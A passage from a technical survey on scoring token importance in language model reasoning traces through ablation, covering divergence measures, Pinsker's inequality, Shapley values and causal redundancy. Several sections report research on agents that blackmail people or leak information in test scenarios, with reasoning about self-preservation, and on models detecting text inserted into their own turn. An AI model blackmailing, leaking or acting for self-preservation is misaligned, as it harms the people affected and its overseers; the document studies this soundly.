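| Placeholder with MCal | 0.0009 | 0.009 |

The correction reduced the bias by a factor of about 170 on MedQA and 21 on MedMCQA. No other method did well on both. Dropping words reduced the bias slightly on one dataset and increased it on the other, so deletion is not a safe default.

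A low bias doesn't guarantee accurate importance scores. Bias is measured from the overall frequency of each answer, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The correction is also fitted to undo every change of answer after ablation, even when the missing words were needed to answer the question. A single linear formula can't restore the missing content, but it can shrink some real effects. Sridhar and colleagues found that their correction improved importance scores for brain scans, but their evidence on explanations of text was a case study of selected questions.

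The method also needs the model's raw scores and a small, fixed set of answers, so it would suit a multiple-choice decision at the end of a trace better than an email written by an agent. The researchers found that the bias grows with the share of the input they ablate, so a correction fitted on inputs missing half their words may not suit a trace missing only one.

### Deleting information and inserting it

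Fluent replacements are not strange in the way a blank is, but they can mislead the model by adding evidence for a different answer. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's replacements did this because they told their editor models which label to aim for. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage a replacement can do.

Deletion, in their sense, is the loss of information that the model was using, and it applies to any replacement, not only to cutting a token out. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information. The replacement may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict the rest of the input and produce internal values that never arose in training. Changing the second "12" to "13" does both, because it removes the correct price and supplies a wrong one. Blanking the "12" lowered the probability of 17 by only 0.04,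 so most of the 0.72 drop from changing it to "13" comes from the wrong price.

If we want to know whether the model uses the number in its context, spoofing it with a false one is more informative than leaving a gap. Spoofing becomes a flaw if we describe the result as the effect of removing the number.

Li and Janson wanted to measure deletion alone. They worked with internal components of a model, such as attention heads, rather than with tokens. Their method replaces a component's value with the constant that does the least harm on average:

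a* = arg minₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the model's normal output for input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. The software finds the best constant, a*, by trial and adjustment, as in ordinary training. This constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any particular input. If another equally uninformative replacement does more harm, the extra harm must come from spoofing. The same is true of replacements drawn at random, because their average harm can't be lower than that of the best constant.

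They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, replacing its value with the best constant did 11.1% as much harm as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the component's average value, and 17.7% as much as using its value on another random sentence. By this measure, most of the harm from the three common methods came from spoofing.

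The definition also covers token embeddings, so a researcher could learn a single placeholder that disturbs a model's decisions as little as possible across many traces. The traces would have to vary, because if nearly all of them contained "12" at the relevant point, the learned placeholder would act like a "12", and the score would be zero even if the answer depended entirely on that number. The placeholder is also optimal only on average, so it may mislead the model in an individual trace.

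### An edit as evidence about the writer

A token can also affect a model's output through what it suggests about the person or system that wrote it. For example, an arithmetic error suggests a careless writer, who is more likely to make other errors. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this kind of inference in models that learn by predicting sequences.

Their main example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings of the expert but never sees where the prize was beforehand. In those recordings, whichever box the expert opens contains the prize, so the model correctly learns P(prize | box opened) = 1. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty. The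 correct probability is ½, because a random choice carries no information about where the prize is. In the notation of causal inference, P(prize | do(box opened)) = ½.

Ortega and colleagues call this error a delusion, and say a model should treat its own actions as interventions and only outside information as evidence. A standard language model can't distinguish the two, because it receives sampled tokens and typed tokens in the same form.

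This is consistent with the earlier result that typing a token and sampling it lead to the same continuations. That result is about what the model writes next, and it holds because the model treats both cases alike. Ortega and colleagues' argument is about why the model writes it. Part of a token's effect may come from what the token implies about hidden facts, and an importance score includes that part.

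An invented example shows how strongly a model might react to a replaced token. Suppose a model's predictions reflect two kinds of writer. Careful writers, who produced 90% of similar texts, write "14" after "3 × 4 =" once in 1,000 times and get a later, unrelated sum wrong 1% of the time. Careless writers, who produced the other 10%, write "14" one time in ten and get the later sum wrong 20% of the time. A researcher then changes the model's answer from "12" to "14".

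| Earlier text | Chance of a careless writer before the edit | After the edit | Error rate on the later sum before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says little about the writer | 10% | 92% | 2.9% | 18.4% |
| Strongly suggests a careful writer | 0.1% | 9% | 1.0% | 2.7% |

In the first row, errors become six times as common in a sum that doesn't use the changed number. The second row illustrates Ortega and colleagues' condition that the problem arises only if there is a latent (hidden) confounder, such as the type of writer here. If the visible text already reveals the confounder, the effect becomes negligible. Long traces with a clear style and subject should therefore be affected less than short ones, although an improbable enough edit can outweigh a lot of earlier evidence.

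This inference counts as part of the token's total effect only if the model could plausibly have written the new token itself. One possible control is to insert an equally unlikely error in a number the answer doesn't depend on. If the answer changes almost as much, the original score is weak evidence of the tested number's effect.

### Do models recognise text they did not write?

Two studies from 2026 tested whether current models react to the origin of the text in their own turn. Both used passages much longer than a token.

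Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, wrote text into a model's turn as if the model had produced it. They wanted harmless material, so that a model wouldn't object to the content alone, and started from 1,527 questions about preferences, such as whether it prefers indie or blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept those on which the model always gave the same answer. They then inserted text that argued for one of the options, in three forms:

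- reasoning that broke off in mid-sentence
- the first 25 or so words of an answer
- a complete earlier reply, followed by a request for a final answer

They recorded two outcomes. Detection meant that the model, when asked afterwards, said that some of its earlier text was not its own. Resistance meant that its final position differed from the one in the inserted text.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, detected 9% to 35% of the passages that opposed its usual preference, depending on the form. It never flagged text it had written itself. It resisted inserted reasoning in 48.6% of cases. More explicit questioning raised detection of inserted reasoning to as much as 95%, so the lower figures understate what the model could recognise.

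Detection and resistance were almost unrelated across models and conditions (correlation 0.08). In 25% of cases with inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference without identifying the text as foreign. In another 11%, it identified the text as foreign but went along with it. Mismatches in style mainly affected detection, while mismatches in preference mainly affected resistance. We therefore can't rule out a reaction to an edit by asking the model whether it noticed one.

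The results from realistic agent tasks are harder to interpret. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of inserted histories in which an assistant had behaved badly, but the researchers had no genuine histories of this kind for comparison. In coding tasks, some models were more likely to claim work as their own when it was successful. The testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue, and removing them changed the detection rates substantially. An ablation study that rebuilds a trace through such software could introduce similar clues without changing the visible text.

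G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used a model's probabilities, rather than its self-reports, to test whether it recognizes its own text. Five models answered the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. The difference was roughly zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion. A version of Llama without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant showed no such difference.

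They traced part of the effect to an internal signal for how surprising the latest token was, given the model's earlier predictions. Changing this signal changed the entropy of the output. The signal may explain missingness bias in generated text, because an unlikely replacement could make the model less certain about everything that follows, including the answer, even if the original token carried no relevant information.

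The two studies imply that an ablation score can mix the effect of a token's content with the model's reaction to the edit. That reaction could make an irrelevant token look important by adding uncertainty, or make an influential token look unimportant by returning the model to its usual answer. Neither study gives a detection rate for single-token edits, and one changed number gives a model far less evidence of an edit than 25 words in another style.

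### Inserted sentences in the blackmail test

Macar and colleagues compared on-policy replacements, which the model could plausibly have produced from the text so far, with off-policy ones, which it could not plausibly have produced. In their blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences that might discourage the model, for example by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or mentioning other options.

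They wrote some off-policy sentences themselves and took others from other models' traces and from the same model's traces in other runs. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model continue from the chosen point many times and used a text-similarity measure to select continuations with the intended meaning. They tested the five positions in each trace with the highest earlier scores, and found similar results at random positions.

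The table shows what happened in the text immediately around each insertion. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
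| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored about a quarter of the off-policy sentences but only 11.4% of the resampled ones. However, resampled sentences changed its plan only slightly more often. Most of the difference in how often it ignored sentences came from cases where it acknowledged the resampled sentence and carried on with its plan. Resampled sentences had a clearer advantage in changing the model's plan in the whistleblowing scenario.

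The final decisions differed more. Off-policy sentences mostly had almost no effect on how often the model blackmailed someone or leaked information. Resampling had larger effects, and resampling some kinds of sentence eliminated the behaviour altogether. A researcher who tried only handwritten sentences could have concluded that the written reasoning hardly mattered.

Macar and colleagues argue that off-policy text reads as out of place, so the model ignores or corrects it. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The same sentence has the same effect whether the model sampled it or a person typed it, so the resampled sentences must have differed from the handwritten ones in wording or content. A doubt the model writes at that point in the trace may refer to the specific plan, while a handwritten one is general, and a specific objection could be more persuasive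 even if both read naturally. Resampling also produces the most doubts at points where the model was already inclined to have them, and its decision may be easier to change there.

### What on-policy replacements cannot test

Keeping replacements on-policy makes the results easier to trust, but it limits what researchers can test. Suppose the model writes "12" after "3 × 4 =" in 9,999 of 10,000 runs. We would need about 10,000 samples to get one alternative, and that alternative might be "twelve", which wouldn't test whether the number matters. The same limit applies to whole sentences, such as the calculations that Bogdan and colleagues resampled.

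On-policy replacements show how the outcome depends on choices the model might have made. They seem better suited to the blackmail scenario, because we want to know what would lead the model to act differently in use. Off-policy replacements can show whether the model uses a piece of content that it almost always writes.

An off-policy result is most convincing when it meets Zhu and colleagues' standard, which is that the new content predicts a specific new decision. An edit's strangeness could explain a general loss of confidence, but not why forcing "14" changes the answer to 19 specifically. A null result may mean that the model ignored the token, corrected it, or detected that it had not generated the token itself. Reporting the probability the model gave each replacement would help readers judge how likely these reactions are.

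## Measuring how far the decision has moved

Let P be the decision distribution from the original trace and Q the one from the changed trace. Several measures can reduce the difference between P and Q to a single importance score, and different measures can rank the same tokens in opposite orders, even when the results are identical.

### Eight measures

In the table, y is the model's original decision and z is an alternative that the researcher picks for comparison. All logarithms are natural.

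| Measure | Formula | Shows direction? | Range | When a probability is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, original against ablated | Σ P log(P/Q) | No | 0 to infinity | Infinite if the edit eliminates a decision |
| KL divergence, ablated against original | Σ Q log(Q/P) | No | 0 to infinity | Infinite if the edit introduces a decision |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q) | No | 0 to 0.693 | Finite |
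| Total variation | Half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q | No | 0 to 1 | Finite |
| Log-probability drop | log P(y) − log Q(y) | Yes | No fixed limits | Infinite if Q(y) is zero |
| Drop in logit difference | log[P(y)/P(z)] − log[Q(y)/Q(z)] | Yes | No fixed limits | Infinite or undefined |
| Probability drop | P(y) − Q(y) | Yes | −1 to 1 | Finite |
| Flip rate | Share of cases in which the top decision changes | No | 0 to 1 | Finite |

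The two directions of KL divergence can give very different scores. The first, KL(original ‖ ablated), is large when an edit nearly eliminates a decision that had some probability. The second, KL(ablated ‖ original), is large when an edit introduces a decision that was almost absent. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files in 0.1% of runs, and in 10% of runs after an ablation. The first direction gives 0.10 and the second gives 0.37. OAR-P uses the first, so it responds less strongly than the second would to tokens that keep a rare action from happening.

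When the distributions are estimated from rollouts, some answers often have a count of zero. In the example of forcing "14" after "3 × 4 =", none of the 100 original rollouts ended in 19, but 70 of the edited ones did. KL(original ‖ edited) is 1.27, while KL(edited ‖ original) is infinite. Adding a small number to every count makes the second value finite, but the result then depends on the number added. Adding 1 gives 2.6, and adding 0.01 gives 5.9. KL divergence estimated from few rollouts also tends to be too high.

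Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with their average, which is zero only where both are zero. In the same example it is 0.35. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for this reason. A culturally specific film title, for example, may have a substantial probability under one condition and almost none under another, which can make KL divergence arbitrarily large. *IHDec* (2026), which scores parts of a prompt by removing them, also cites its symmetry, on the grounds that neither distribution is the reference. That argument is weaker for token ablation, where the original trace is a natural reference.

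Dividing Jensen-Shannon divergence by log 2 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) uses this version to weight tokens in training. Like KL divergence and total variation, Jensen-Shannon divergence has no sign, so the paper takes the sign from the reward for the whole solution.

The three signed measures in the table are positive if the token supported the original decision. One of them uses the difference between the logits of two options, y and z. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and their difference equals log[P(y)/P(z)]. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this measure most for experiments that replace a model's activations. Adding 2 to one option's logit always changes the logit difference by 2, but they point out that it can raise the option's probability by 1 percentage point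 or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The logit difference also excludes changes that affect both options equally. If an edit makes the model more likely to answer with any number, the logits for 17 and 18 rise equally and their difference stays the same. But this also means a shift towards a third answer can go unnoticed. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) reduces this risk by comparing the correct answer's logit with the mean over all four options, and separately checks whether the correct answer ranks first.

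A probability near 0 can't fall much further, and one near 1 can't rise much further. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether different measures would reveal two attention heads known to worsen GPT-2 small's performance. The correct name started with an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. Measuring the change in probability revealed only one of the two heads, while logit difference and KL divergence revealed both. Similarly, in token ablation, if the answer has a probability of 0.97, masking a distractor can raise it by at most 0.03.

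The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Zhang and Nanda added noise to a subject's name in GPT-2 XL, then restored the activations at different tokens of the name. Restoring the last token had 1.74 times the effect of restoring the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 0.77 times the effect when they measured logit difference.

Flip rate records only whether the top decision changed. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, object that a rise in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as a change while a rise from 1% to 49% doesn't. They use total variation instead. They prefer it to KL divergence because it is symmetric and gives less weight to shifts between very small probabilities, which are unlikely to affect the model's choice. In one example, inserting "joyous" before "horses" moved a model's judgement about whether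 the horses were scrawny by 0.7.

### Two tokens, opposite rankings

Suppose a customer service agent can approve a refund, refuse it or report the customer for fraud. A researcher ablates two tokens in its trace, one at a time.

| Decision | Original | Token A ablated | Token B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Refuse | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.4795 |
| Report for fraud | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

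The scores below use "approve" as the original decision and "refuse" as the alternative.

| Measure | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, original against ablated | 0.049 | 0.182 |
| KL divergence, ablated against original | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Total variation | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Log-probability drop | 0.357 | −0.039 |
| Drop in logit difference | 0.644 | 0.024 |
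| Probability drop | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Top decision changes | Yes | No |

Token B is almost four times as important as token A by KL divergence in the usual direction, but A is three times as important as B by total variation. Only A changes what the agent is most likely to do. B's high KL score comes from the fraud report, which became 100 times less likely. That adds 0.05 × log 100 = 0.23 to the sum, and small negative terms from the other two decisions bring the total down to 0.182.

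Whether B deserves the higher score depends on what the third decision is. If hardly anyone would see that answer, 5 percentage points spread over two other answers would be a minor change. But a false fraud report could do serious harm, and an investigator may most want to find the token responsible for 99% of those reports.

Two of the signed measures also have opposite signs for B. Ablating B made approval slightly more likely, so the drop in probability is negative. But the probability of refusal rose by a larger proportion, so the drop in logit difference is positive.

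Flip rate works here only if we compare the most probable decisions. If we sampled decisions instead, two draws from the original distribution would differ 54.5% of the time. A draw from the original distribution would differ from a draw made after ablating A 55.3% of the time, and from one made after ablating B 52.4% of the time. The edit that changes the most probable decision would therefore have almost the same flip rate as no edit.

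### What a near-zero KL divergence rules out

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL score into a limit on how far any probability can have moved. Let S be any set of decisions, such as all the answers that a marking program accepts. Then

|P(S) − Q(S)| ≤ √(KL(P ‖ Q) / 2)

The proof has three steps, with p for P(S) and q for Q(S).

1. Merge the decisions into two groups, those in S and those outside it. Merging discards detail, so it can't increase KL divergence. KL(P ‖ Q) is therefore at least k = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].
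2. Consider the gap k − 2(p − q)². As q changes, the slope of this gap is (q − p) × [1/(q(1 − q)) − 4].
3. The product q(1 − q) is never more than ¼, so the square bracket is never negative. The gap therefore falls until q reaches p and rises after that. Its lowest value is at q = p, where it is zero. So k is at least 2(p − q)², and rearranging gives the inequality.

For token A, the limit is √(0.049/2), or about 0.156, and the largest real change was 0.15. For token B, the limit is 0.30 and the largest real change was 0.05. A low KL score therefore shows that no decision's probability changed much, but a high score doesn't show that any did. The score must be 0.0002 or less to guarantee that no set of decisions changed in probability by more than one percentage point. When the score is above 2, the limit is greater than 1, so the inequality doesn't rule out any change.

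A small change in probabilities does not guarantee a small KL score. Suppose an edit lowers one decision's probability from 0.01 to q and lowers no others. The probability of any set of decisions then changes by at most 0.01, but KL divergence grows without limit as q approaches zero.

Li and colleagues use the inequality to argue that a token with a score near zero can't have much effect on whether the answer is correct. Masking the first "12" in the pens example gave a KL divergence of 0.0014, so it can't have moved the probability of 17 by more than 2.6 percentage points. This limit applies only to the token's direct effect.

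The inequality also helps interpret published scores. In the blackmail study by Macar and colleagues, removing sentences about self-preservation gave KL divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003. If these are in nats, the rate of blackmail changed by at most 2 to 4 percentage points on average, apart from sampling error. A researcher who has both distributions can instead compute the total variation, which is exactly the largest change in the probability of any set of decisions.

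### Where to read the decision

All these measures need a decision distribution, but an answer of several tokens has more than one position where a researcher could read it. Suppose a model writes 17 as two tokens, "1" and "7", and an edit changes its answer to 18. A researcher who reads the probabilities just before the answer sees no change, because both answers start with "1" and the whole effect appears at the second digit.

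Li and colleagues compared three ways of reading the answer, which they call outcome definitions.

- Last-token logits are the model's raw scores for the next token at the end of the text.
- The answer-span average is the mean of the logits at all the positions that predict a token of the answer.
- Joint answer likelihood is the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens as the model first wrote them.

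They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with masking scores based on each readout and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems. The last row shows ordinary training, which gives every token equal credit.

| Readout | GSM8K accuracy (%) | MATH500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token logits | 91.5 | 78.0 |
| Answer-span average | 92.0 | 78.4 |
| Joint answer likelihood | 91.0 | 77.3 |
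| Even credit | 90.5 | 75.8 |

The gaps between the readouts are too small to show which is best. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so one percentage point is about 13 problems, and the standard error of a single score near 92% is about 0.7 points. On MATH500, the largest gap is five or six problems, or about one point, and each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points. All three models answered the same problems, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than these standard errors imply. But Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and two runs with the same readout could easily differ by a point. The readouts rank in the same order on both benchmarks, but this is only weak support for the ranking because both benchmarks test the same three trained models.

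The runs also differ in more than the readout. Li and colleagues computed KL divergence for the first two readouts but used the drop in the score for joint likelihood. They suggest that joint likelihood did worst because a single number misses changes among the other possible answers. Another explanation is that the drop has a sign, so tokens that made the answer less likely get the lowest scores instead of high ones. The answer-span average run also began with last-token logits, because early in training the model didn't reliably mark its answer with the required tags.

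Averaging logits across the answer's positions can hide a mask's effect, and these accuracy figures don't measure how often that happens. If a mask raises a token's logit at one position and lowers it by the same amount at the next, the average stays the same and the score is zero. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the averaged logits doesn't bound the change in the probabilities of complete answers, because the averages don't correspond to those probabilities.

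Computing KL divergence at each position and then averaging avoids this cancellation. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that reason in internal vectors rather than words. If the edit affects only one token, the average still shrinks as the answer gets longer.

Their study also shows that two readouts of the same steps can support different conclusions. On yes-or-no questions, they measured the support for each answer after every reasoning step. The model strongly favoured one answer from early on when they scored both in a fixed template, but a probe applied to the internal vectors showed substantial support for both until the last step. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so the template is the better guide to what the model would have answered at that point.

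### Decisions in free text

An agent's email has no short list of possible answers to compare, but a second model, called a judge, can sort the outputs into categories such as "threatens the recipient" and "doesn't". Every measure in this section then applies, and the score refers to an outcome people care about. The score misses changes within a category, so an edit that turns an explicit threat into a veiled one scores zero. Merging categories can hide a change in the distribution but can't create one, so it is safer to start with fine categories and merge them later.

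The judge also makes mistakes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports an audit in which a judge correctly decided whether an explanation mentioned an object removed from a picture in 130 of 141 cases, or 92.2%. If a judge made errors at this rate in both directions, a real fall in threats from 60% to 20% would look like a fall from 58% to 25%. Such errors only shrink the effect, but a judge that reacts to a change in style caused by the edit could produce an effect where there is none.

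Another approach is to compare the meanings of the outputs without naming any categories. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses embeddings in a five-step method called distribution-based sensitivity analysis, which needs only the model's outputs, not its probabilities. The paper applies the method to words in a prompt, but it would work equally well with regeneration from a changed token in a trace.

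1. Replace one word with a close synonym. They had GPT-4 suggest several for each word.
2. Sample many responses to the original text and to the changed one. Their code draws 40 of each by default.
3. Convert every response into an embedding.
4. Compute the energy distance, 2A − B − C. Here A is the average distance between responses from different groups, and B and C are the average distances within each group.
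5. Shuffle the responses between the groups 500 times and count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.

They then average the distances and p-values over all the synonyms. Subtracting B and C makes the score meaningful, because two samples of free text usually differ even without an edit. The embeddings prevent a rewording from counting as a large change. For example, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" should get nearly the same embeddings. But "The total is 17 pounds" and "The total is 18 pounds" might too, so a change of decision can also get a low score.

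Rauba and colleagues wanted a distance that captures more than a shift in the average response, but the cosine distance they chose doesn't do this. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the cosine distance between u and v is 1 − u·v. If a and b are the average embeddings of the two groups, the energy distance becomes

2(1 − a·b) − (1 − a·a) − (1 − b·b) = ‖a − b‖²

The score is the squared distance between the average reply before the edit and the average reply after it. It is zero whenever those averages are the same, even if the agent's replies split between two positions before the edit and between two quite different ones after it. A score based on the ordinary straight-line distances between individual replies would detect that change. In the reported tests, the two scores ranked words similarly, so the problem may be rare in practice.

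The method's results are hard to check because nobody knows the true importance of each word. In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. The rankings from different models also agreed poorly, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.44. Rauba and colleagues take this as evidence that the models rely on different words, but random variation in the scores would also lower the correlations. Replacing a word with a synonym, such as "12" with "twelve", tests sensitivity to wording more than dependence on content.

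### Which measure suits which question

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Did this token make the decision more or less likely? | Log-probability drop |
| Did it favour one option over another? | Drop in logit difference |
| How much would the outcomes change in use? | Probability drop for one outcome, total variation for all of them |
| Did the edit nearly eliminate a rare decision, or introduce one? | KL divergence in the matching direction |
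| Which tokens matter most across many traces, on one scale? | Total variation or scaled Jensen-Shannon divergence |
| Would the model's most likely answer be different? | Flip rate, using the top decision |
| Did an agent's free text become more harmful? | Probability drop for a category assigned by a judge |
| Did free text change in some way nobody anticipated? | Energy distance between embeddings |

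Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, because each takes little effort once the model has run and agreement between them is stronger evidence than any single measure. If there are only a few possible decisions, researchers can also publish both distributions for each important token, so readers can calculate whichever measure fits their question.

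## Tokens that repeat or back up one another

When tokens back one another up, leave-one-out scoring can miss every token that an answer depends on. Removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged, but removing all of them changes it.

The pens trace has two copies of "12". For simplicity, suppose the chance of 17 is 0.95 as long as either copy remains and 0.60 if a researcher masks both. It stays well above zero because the model can often work out 3 × 4 from the question. Masking either copy alone changes nothing, so both tokens score 0, even though masking them together lowers the chance by 0.35.

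Leave-one-out instead overstates the combined effect of two tokens when an answer needs both. If masking either token lowers the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.60, and masking both also leaves it at 0.60, each token scores 0.35. The scores add up to 0.70, twice the drop from masking both.

### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a joint effect among the tokens that produce it. We remove the tokens one at a time, in every possible order, and record how far the chance of the original decision falls at each removal. A token's Shapley value is the average fall when that token is removed. If we remove the first "12" and then the second, the chance falls by 0 and then by 0.35. In the reverse order, the fall is 0 for the second copy and 0.35 for the first. Each copy's Shapley value is therefore 0.175.

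For n tokens, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S + i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the chance of the original decision when only the tokens in the set S remain, and the sum runs over every set that doesn't contain token i. The values always add up to the effect of masking all the tokens.

But a Shapley value doesn't show whether two tokens can substitute for each other or only have an effect together. Each copy of "12" gets 0.175, and so does each of two tokens that must both be present for the answer. An interaction score distinguishes the two cases. For a pair, it is v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither).

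| Score | Either token is enough | The answer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, each token | 0 | 0.35 |
| Masking both | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value, each token | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Interaction of the pair | −0.35 | 0.35 |

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute such scores for every set of words in a question, using log odds instead of probabilities. Their example of a positive interaction is "green hand", which means a beginner only if both words are present.

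Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, proposed Shapley values for written reasoning. A reader objected that the formula lets tokens join in any order, while the order of a text matters. For fixed-text ablation, one can answer that the formula averages over orders of removal and the remaining tokens keep their places in the text. The objection is stronger for regeneration. Splitting credit equally between the two "12"s doesn't account for the fact that the model wrote the second partly because it had written the first, and might never have written it otherwise.

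### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers met the same problem when they tried to define causes by what would have happened without them. In 1748, David Hume defined a cause as something that comes before its effect and without which the effect would not have happened. In *Causation* (1973), Lewis developed this idea into a theory in which a chain of events, each depending on the one before, links a cause to its effect. In *Causation as Influence* (2004), he called it obvious that "the simplest counterfactual analysis breaks down" when causes are redundant.

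Redundant causes come in two kinds. In overdetermination, two causes both operate and either alone would have been enough, as when two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest. In preemption, one cause produces the effect, and the other would have produced it if the first had been absent. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without her throw, but we still want to say that Suzy broke it.

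Hitchcock (2007) reports that many authors, though not Lewis, count overdetermination as a counterexample to the view that effects must depend on their causes. He found none of the many proposed solutions entirely satisfactory.

Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* gives an influential definition based on structural equations, in which an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

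1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. We can set some other variables so that the outcome depends on the event. These settings must not change the outcome by themselves while the event is in place.
3. The cause includes nothing unnecessary. Dropping a match can cause a fire, but dropping a match and sneezing can't.

The equations are deterministic, so suppose the model decodes greedily and answers 17 if at least one "12" remains and 18 otherwise. To test the first copy, we blank the second. The answer is still 17, but blanking the first copy as well would change it to 18, so the first copy is a cause. The second copy is a cause by the same reasoning.

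*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. The second "12" was in the trace, so we can't blank it while testing the first. Neither copy is then a cause by itself, but the pair is a cause and each copy is part of it. If the answer had needed both copies, each would have been a cause by itself. The modified definition therefore distinguishes the two columns of the table, while the original definition and the Shapley value treat them alike.

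Preemption is harder to detect in a trace. Suppose the model uses the second "12" for the price and would use the first only if the second were missing. The second copy is then Suzy's rock and the first is Billy's. Masking would produce the same results if the model used both copies, so no combination of masks can distinguish the two cases.

Halpern handles the bottle case by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it. The bottle then stays whole if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. The equivalent test for the trace is to blank the second "12" while holding what the first "12" contributes to the model's computation at its original level. This requires editing activations, because that contribution is inside the network.

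Researchers who delete parts of a network often find that other parts seem to compensate. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested whether those other parts are backups that switch on when needed. They had four models judge statements true or false, and gradually weakened the internal signal that carried the verdict. Of 81 later directions in the models' activations, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those worked against the signal. These 52 already opposed the verdict in the normal run, and they opposed it less when the signal was weakened.

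A token could support an answer and also trigger some opposition to it. Masking the token would remove both effects, so its score would be low even though nothing had taken its place.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A token is necessary for an answer if removing it from the full trace makes the answer much less likely. It is sufficient if adding it to a run without the trace makes the answer much more likely. Neither "12" in the pens example is necessary, because the other remains when one is removed, but adding either one to a trace with both masked raises the chance of 17 from 0.60 to 0.95. Qian and colleagues used the same idea when they combined "drop" and "hold" scores to trace agents' actions.

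In August 2026, Zhao, He and colleagues, in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, measured both properties inside a model. They edited a token's residual stream, the running set of activations that each layer reads and adds to at the token's position. With x for the question, c for the reasoning, a for the correct answer and hᵢ for the internal state at token i, the scores are

- necessity: log P(a | x, c) − log P(a | x, c with hᵢ set to zero)
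- sufficiency: log P(a | x, with hᵢ inserted) − log P(a | x)

For sufficiency, they give the model the question alone and insert the token's state at the final position, where the model predicts the answer.

On 100 solutions to math problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two rankings had an average correlation of −0.07. The top 30% of tokens in each ranking had an overlap of 0.28. If 0.28 is the share of tokens the two groups have in common, random rankings would give 0.30 on average, so the overlap is no better than chance.

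Both rankings were still informative. Keeping the most necessary tokens preserved the answer better than keeping tokens chosen at random or by position, and inserting the most sufficient states recovered more of the answer than inserting random ones. In one solution, the numbers 4, 30 and 120 had high necessity scores, while words about buying, spending and currency had high sufficiency scores.

The sufficiency score is easy to misread because a token's internal state also reflects the text before it. In "Adding 5 gives", the state at "gives" may already encode 17. Inserting that state would reveal the answer, even though typing the word "gives" after the question would not help. The score measures the information stored at a position, whereas masking or inserting a token in the text also tests the token's own content.

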